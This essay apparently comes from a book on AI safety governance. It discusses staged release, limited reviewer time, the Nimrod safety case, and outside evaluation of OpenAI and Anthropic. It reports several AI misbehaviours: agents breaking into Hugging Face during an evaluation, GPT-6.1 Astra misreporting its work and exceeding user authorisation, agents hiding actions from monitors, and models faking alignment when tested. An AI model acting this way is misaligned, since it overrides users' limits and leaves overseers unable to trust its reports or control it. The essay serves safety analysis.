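OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and restored limited access.

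Staging has to begin before anyone uses the model for real work, because a model can cause damage while its developer is still training or testing it. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the model would behave.

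OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring early on, and depends more on the model being aligned as the model gains more access.

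OpenAI also uses several layers of protection so that no single one has to work every time. As with the ten papers, the value of this depends on whether the layers fail independently. If four layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. But if 1% of attacks use a trick that defeats all four, at least one in 100 gets through.

### When reviewers run out of time

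People have to examine the results at every stage, and they can't always keep up. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

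Time is also short inside the company, according to David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and has since left. He argues that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Suppose AI agents submit 100 proposals a month, each needing 20 hours of review, and the reviewers have a total of 400 hours a month. They could spend four hours on each proposal and miss many of the flaws, or review 20 properly and leave 80 unread, which would create a backlog of 960 after a year. AI-written code creates the same problem, because a model can write a program much faster than a person can understand it.

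Besides limiting submissions, the developer can use the cost rule to decide where reviewers spend their time. An hour of review with a 1% chance of preventing a $10 million loss is worth $100,000, while an hour with a 20% chance of preventing a $50,000 loss is worth $10,000. A reviewer should therefore start with the proposal where an error is less likely but far more expensive.

Reviewing a random sample of proposals also lets the developer estimate the error rate. If reviewers choose 20 proposals at random out of 100 and find serious flaws in two, the true rate is probably between 1% and 32%. The best guess is that about eight of the 80 unread proposals are seriously flawed, so the developer shouldn't act on an unread proposal if a flaw in it could do lasting harm.

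### A safety case that reassured and was wrong

Developers have started to require a safety case before going ahead with a new model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments such a case could use. A developer might argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might instead rely on the judgement of AI advisers, and would then need good evidence that those advisers are credible.

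But writing a safety case can reassure people without making anything safer. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the fire risk and that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

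Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. Producing the safety case became paperwork. BAE presented its part as finished although it had left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to check the work properly.

All these people relied on the same assumption, so their agreement added little, as with the ten papers. The 30 years of flying were real evidence, but they could not rule out a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe. An AI-written safety case could be more misleading about unresolved hazards, because an AI can easily write a convincing paragraph about every hazard on the list. In BAE's documents, an unresolved hazard was at least visible to anyone who looked.

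### OpenAI's conditions for new training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI published its views on safety cases for training the most advanced AI models. As quoted by thezvi, it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. New abilities emerge with each generation of AI, so engineers know less about what they are assessing.

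OpenAI's guidelines cover the model's alignment, the design of its training, isolation and monitoring. Staff should write down dissenting views and imagine in advance how the training run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run, and the company must be able to pause it or return to an earlier version.

thezvi considers this far better than existing practice, but doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give more people a veto, including board members and technical staff. He also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a model that tried to escape every week and failed each time could appear to have a clean record.

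The company has since shown that it will sometimes stop. Later in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI may have given up less by cancelling the release than it would have by abandoning the model, because it hopes to train the same underlying model further.

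The decision to resume training was harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after a pause to strengthen its security. Separately, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone outside OpenAI therefore still had to trust its claim that the fixes worked.

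### Letting outsiders check

Outside reviewers have less reason than a developer's own staff to want a proposal approved. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

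In September, Anthropic promised to bring evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it with "employee-like access". The two companies have since taken quite different approaches.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Broadly comparable to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the assessment |
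| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Mainly alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can require limited redactions | Terms differ between assessors |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's conditions for a good outside review. Reviewers need the skill to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need independence from the company, enough access to see how it trained the model, and freedom to publish. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

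OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

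Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She thinks talking to employees helps reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

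Apollo's assignment also shows how separate findings can depend on one assumption. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If that reasoning is hard to detect, finding no attempts in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence that there were none. Apollo would do well to settle the detection question first.

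Even when an outside evaluator has very good access, the public may be left with little to check. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

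His argument is reasonable, but it means METR could examine evidence that everyone else has to take on trust. METR is also working with both companies, so an error in its methods could affect what the public believes about each of them. It would help if a second group examined the unredacted evidence, especially with different methods.

### Whether the successor is safe to deploy

The last claim in the six-claim example is that the successor is safe to deploy, but it doesn't specify who will use the successor or for what. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties any safety case to a given context, so the reviewer should start by asking for that context.

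Suppose the developer trains the successor in isolation and gets five favourable results from benchmarks, disguised tests and audits. Each result on its own would double the odds that the successor is safe. Starting from even odds, five independent results would give 97% confidence. But all five are reliable evidence only if the successor behaves the same way when it recognises a test. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, and the results would then be favourable whether or not it is safe, the confidence is only 82%.

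An 18% chance of releasing a dangerous system to millions of people is far too high if the harm could be irreversible. The same chance might be acceptable for the month-long trial with 50 employees. If the worst outcome were $1 million of repairable damage, the expected loss would be about $180,000, which the developer could weigh against what it would learn from the trial. The developer would first need good evidence that the damage would be limited. Someone who didn't build the isolation should try to break it, because the Hugging Face incident showed that such barriers can fail.

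Before the trial starts, the developer should write down which events would end it and give someone outside the product team the power to stop it. A reviewer should write the strongest argument against going ahead, and an outside assessor should be able to see the original results, including the unfavourable ones.

Suppose 50 employees each give the successor 20 tasks a day for 20 working days, and reviewers find no serious failure in the 20,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent and the reviewers miss nothing, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.015%. A public service that handles a million tasks a day could still have up to 150 serious failures daily at that rate. The result might justify a second trial with 500 employees, but it wouldn't justify a public release. If the successor could tell that it was on trial, the result might not justify the second trial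 either.
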